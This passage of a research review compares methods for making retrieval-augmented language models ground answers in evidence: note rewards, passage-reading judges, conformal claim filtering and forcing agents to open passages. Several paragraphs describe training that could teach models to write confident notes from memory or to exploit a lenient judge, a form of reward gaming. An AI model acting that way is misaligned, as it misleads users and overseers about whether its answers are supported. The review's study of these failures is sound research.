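Most of the gain came from letting the model take notes. The evidence reward raised scores by 0.007 to 0.031 on the multi-hop benchmarks and lowered them by 0.033 on PopQA, but with 500 questions per benchmark, differences this small could be due to chance. Requiring a summary gave worse results than not using one on two of the four benchmarks, because otherwise correct attempts without a summary received no reward, which made rewards rare. The large improvement on 2WikiMultiHopQA is partly due to a weak starting point,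 since two other trained search systems scored 0.491 and 0.554 there.

A more basic problem with the evidence reward is that the judging model is given the note and the correct answer but not the passages. It can check whether the note leads to the answer, but not whether the passages support the note. A note that reads "Maren was 56 when the bridge opened" would earn nearly full marks even if the model being trained had found no birth date. Training could therefore teach a model to write confident notes from memory.

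Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, used a judge that also reads the passages. Their method, CRAFT, leaves retrieval alone and trains a model to write four labelled parts: a plan, a list of the passages it will use, its reasoning, and the answer. One reward is for the format, one for choosing the gold passages and one for an exactly matching answer. The last comes from Qwen3-30B-A3B, which checks four things:

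- the reasoning follows the plan
- it cites only the passages on the list
- the answer follows from the reasoning
- the cited passages support the claims

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B. "Faithful" is the percentage of outputs that the judge passed overall.

| Version | MuSiQue: exact match | Faithful | HotpotQA: exact match | Faithful | 2WikiMultiHopQA: exact match | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
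| Before training | 35.8 | 58.5 | 56.5 | 83.3 | 57.9 | 76.9 |
| Trained to imitate examples | 31.0 | 51.2 | 57.8 | 83.4 | 62.7 | 79.0 |
| Trained on rewards, without the judge's | 51.5 | 82.0 | 62.5 | 94.8 | 76.5 | 94.7 |
| Trained on all four rewards | 53.1 | 83.9 | 64.1 | 96.3 | 78.2 | 96.8 |

Training for faithfulness did not lower accuracy here. Across 12 comparisons, the judge's reward added an average of 1.75 points to exact match and 1.89 to faithfulness, but most of the gain came from the rewards for correct answers and gold passages. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, did not improve.

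Other studies found that accuracy fell when the reward was too strong or came too early. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), rewarding faithfulness from the start of training slightly lowered accuracy, so the developers rewarded correct answers first and phased in the other rewards later. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) varied the weight of the faithfulness reward on medical questions. Accuracy rose from 74.6% without the reward to 75.1% at a weight of 0.5, then fell to 74.1% at a weight of 1, where the model had begun to hedge. The evidence-use score kept improving, so choosing the weight by that score alone would have led to the least accurate setting.

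A judge that reads the passages comes closer to answering the objection about quotations, but it also makes mistakes. Liu and colleagues had two people label 500 MuSiQue outputs. The judge agreed with them on 91.6% of decisions about whether the cited passages supported the claims, but it passed 25 (23%) of the 108 outputs that the annotators had failed on this point. The same judge produced the faithfulness scores in the table, so a model that learned to exploit its errors would score well.

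### Filtering claims with a statistical guarantee

Instead of changing how a model writes, a system can delete the claims it trusts least. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tests a way to set the cut-off so that a chosen share of responses, such as 90%, has no unsupported claim left. The method, called conformal factuality, works as follows:

1. The system searches up to three times and writes a response.
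2. A language model splits the response into single factual claims.
3. Each claim c gets a score R(c). With x as the question, d as a retrieved passage and sim as the similarity of two texts from −1 to 1, the score is the highest value of sim(x, d) × sim(c, d) over all passages, or 0 if that is negative.
4. On a set of n calibration questions, a language model that sees the passages and the reference answer labels each claim as supported or not. For each question, the system records the highest score of any unsupported claim, or 0 if there is none.
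5. It sorts these n values from lowest to highest and takes the one at position k as the threshold, where k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and 1 − α is the target.
6. For a new question, it keeps only the claims that score at least as high as the threshold.

Suppose nine calibration questions have the values 0, 0, 0, 0.21, 0.28, 0.33, 0.37, 0.44 and 0.52, and the target is 80%. Then k = 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth value, 0.44. If the new question is of the same kind as the others, its value is equally likely to fall at any of the ten positions in the order. The chance that it is no higher than the eighth calibration value is therefore at least 8 in 10, and when it is no higher, the filter removes every unsupported claim.

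The guarantee is

P(every remaining claim has support) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds on average over questions and calibration sets, not for any one answer. It assumes the calibration questions and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as when both are random draws from the same source. It also assumes the support labels are right, although a language model assigns them. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) found that the method breaks down easily when the questions change or distractors appear.

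The multi-hop study used 60 questions from each of three benchmarks, repeatedly split into 30 for calibration and 30 for testing. Without the filter, 55.6% to 76.0% of responses contained only supported claims, depending on the model and benchmark. With the filter set to a 95% target, 95.8% to 97.2% did, but a response counts as fully supported even if the filter removes all its claims. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini on HotpotQA.

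| Target | Responses with at least one claim left | Claims kept | Fully supported, among those with a claim left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 79.8% | 53.4% | 76.9% |
| 90% | 51.8% | 27.9% | 83.8% |
| 95% | 10.8% | 5.2% | 78.5% |

At the 95% target, 97.2% of all responses passed, but 89.2% were empty, so only about 8% were both non-empty and fully supported. The 78.5% figure is rough because it is based on about three responses per test.

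Part of the loss comes from the small calibration set. With 30 questions and a 95% target, k is 31 × 0.95, rounded up to 30, so the single worst calibration question sets the threshold. The true level is 30/31, or 96.8%, stricter than requested. With 100 calibration questions, k would be 96, and the fifth-worst question would set the threshold.

The score also works poorly for multi-hop questions because one of its factors is the similarity between the passage and the original question. Passage 3 mentions neither the Ardell Bridge nor Corran Steel, so a correct claim about Maren's birth date would get a low score. "She was 56" resembles no passage, so the filter could easily delete the answer and keep the fact that Corran Steel built the bridge. The output would then be non-empty and fully supported, but it would not answer the question. Meanwhile, "The founder was born on 2 May 1881" closely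 resembles passage 4 and could pass the filter.

In a follow-up, *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) let an agent choose its own searches and compared each passage with the query that found it. This should help with passages from later hops. With Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA and a 95% target, the system kept 27.1% of the claims, up from 8.4% in the earlier study. The search procedure also changed, and they did not run the two versions side by side.

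The filter still left most responses empty with a newer model. On Natural Questions, a mostly single-hop benchmark, 65.3% of the responses by OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna were fully supported without the filter. With the filter at the 95% target, only 17.2% of responses had any claims left, and 89.1% of those were fully supported. Out of 100 questions, the filter therefore cut the number of responses with an unsupported claim from about 35 to 2, but it also cut the number of fully supported responses from 65 to 15 and left the other 83 empty. The filter may suit settings where a false statement does much more harm than no answer. It takes little computing, since a new question needs only one extra call to split the response into claims, plus the similarity scores.

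### Making an agent open a passage

A search agent often sees only short snippets of each result and must make a separate request to read the full text. Roh and Han (2026) found in *Before Reasoning Can Fail* that agents sometimes answer from the snippets alone. With GPT-5-mini at its lowest reasoning setting, the agent opened an average of 0.35 passages per MuSiQue question.

Their remedy, Read-Gate, is a rule in the program that runs the agent. If the agent tries to answer before opening any passage, the program rejects the answer and tells the agent to read a promising passage first. The table shows the results on 1,000 questions per benchmark, with a language model judging the answers.

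| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the gate | 79.6% | 64.4% | 34.2% |
| Accuracy with the gate | 82.8% | 69.7% | 43.6% |
| Passages opened per question, without and with | 0.81 and 1.03 | 0.77 and 1.06 | 0.35 and 1.00 |
| Retrieved tokens per question, without and with | 8,227 and 9,011 | 12,721 and 14,783 | 9,711 and 14,192 |
| Accuracy when the program inserts the text itself | 79.5% | 57.0% | 38.1% |

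Forcing the agent to read raised accuracy by 14.9 to 19.9 points on the questions it had originally answered without reading. A firmer instruction in the prompt made the agent read more often but did not produce the same gain in accuracy.

The last row shows a control in which the program added the text of the top search result to the conversation instead of making the agent request it. This helped less, and it made results worse on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Roh and Han take the result as evidence that the act of requesting a passage matters. The inserted text may also have confused the agent, which sometimes thanked the user for the extra context and never gave an answer. In a further test on 500 MuSiQue questions, inserting the text as if the agent had requested it gained 5.2 points, compared with 8.2 for the gate, and the confidence intervals overlap widely.

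The gate did not help an agent that already read enough. With GPT-5-mini at medium effort, accuracy on 100 questions per benchmark stayed the same on HotpotQA and fell by 7 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 4 on MuSiQue. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the share of runs that hit the step limit rose from 15% to 35%. On the full set of MuSiQue questions, medium effort without the gate reached 67.1%, compared with 43.6% for low effort with it. More thinking does not always lead to more reading, however. When Roh and Han turned on thinking in Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of MuSiQue questions it answered without opening a passage rose by 42.6 points, and accuracy fell by 7.3.

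Opening a passage is even weaker evidence that an answer is supported than quoting one. On questions where the agent read something both with and without the gate, it was just as likely with the gate as without it to read gold evidence and still answer wrongly. The gate therefore affects whether the agent reads, but not how well it reasons afterwards. It also requires only one passage, although a MuSiQue question needs two to four, so an agent could open passage 1 of the Ardell example, learn the builder and the opening date, and guess the rest.

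A stricter rule did not solve this in a harder search task. In *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail*, Li and Zhao (2026) gave an agent 540 questions, each describing one scientific paper it had to find. After each search, the rule required the agent to look inside a candidate paper before it could search again or answer. The agent made 27.4% more requests to look inside papers, but it examined the right paper on 199 questions, up from 191. Accuracy was 24.6% with and without the rule, which corrected 60 answers and made 60 others wrong. On about half of the questions (277 without the rule, 273 with it), the right paper appeared in the search results but the agent never opened it and answered wrongly.
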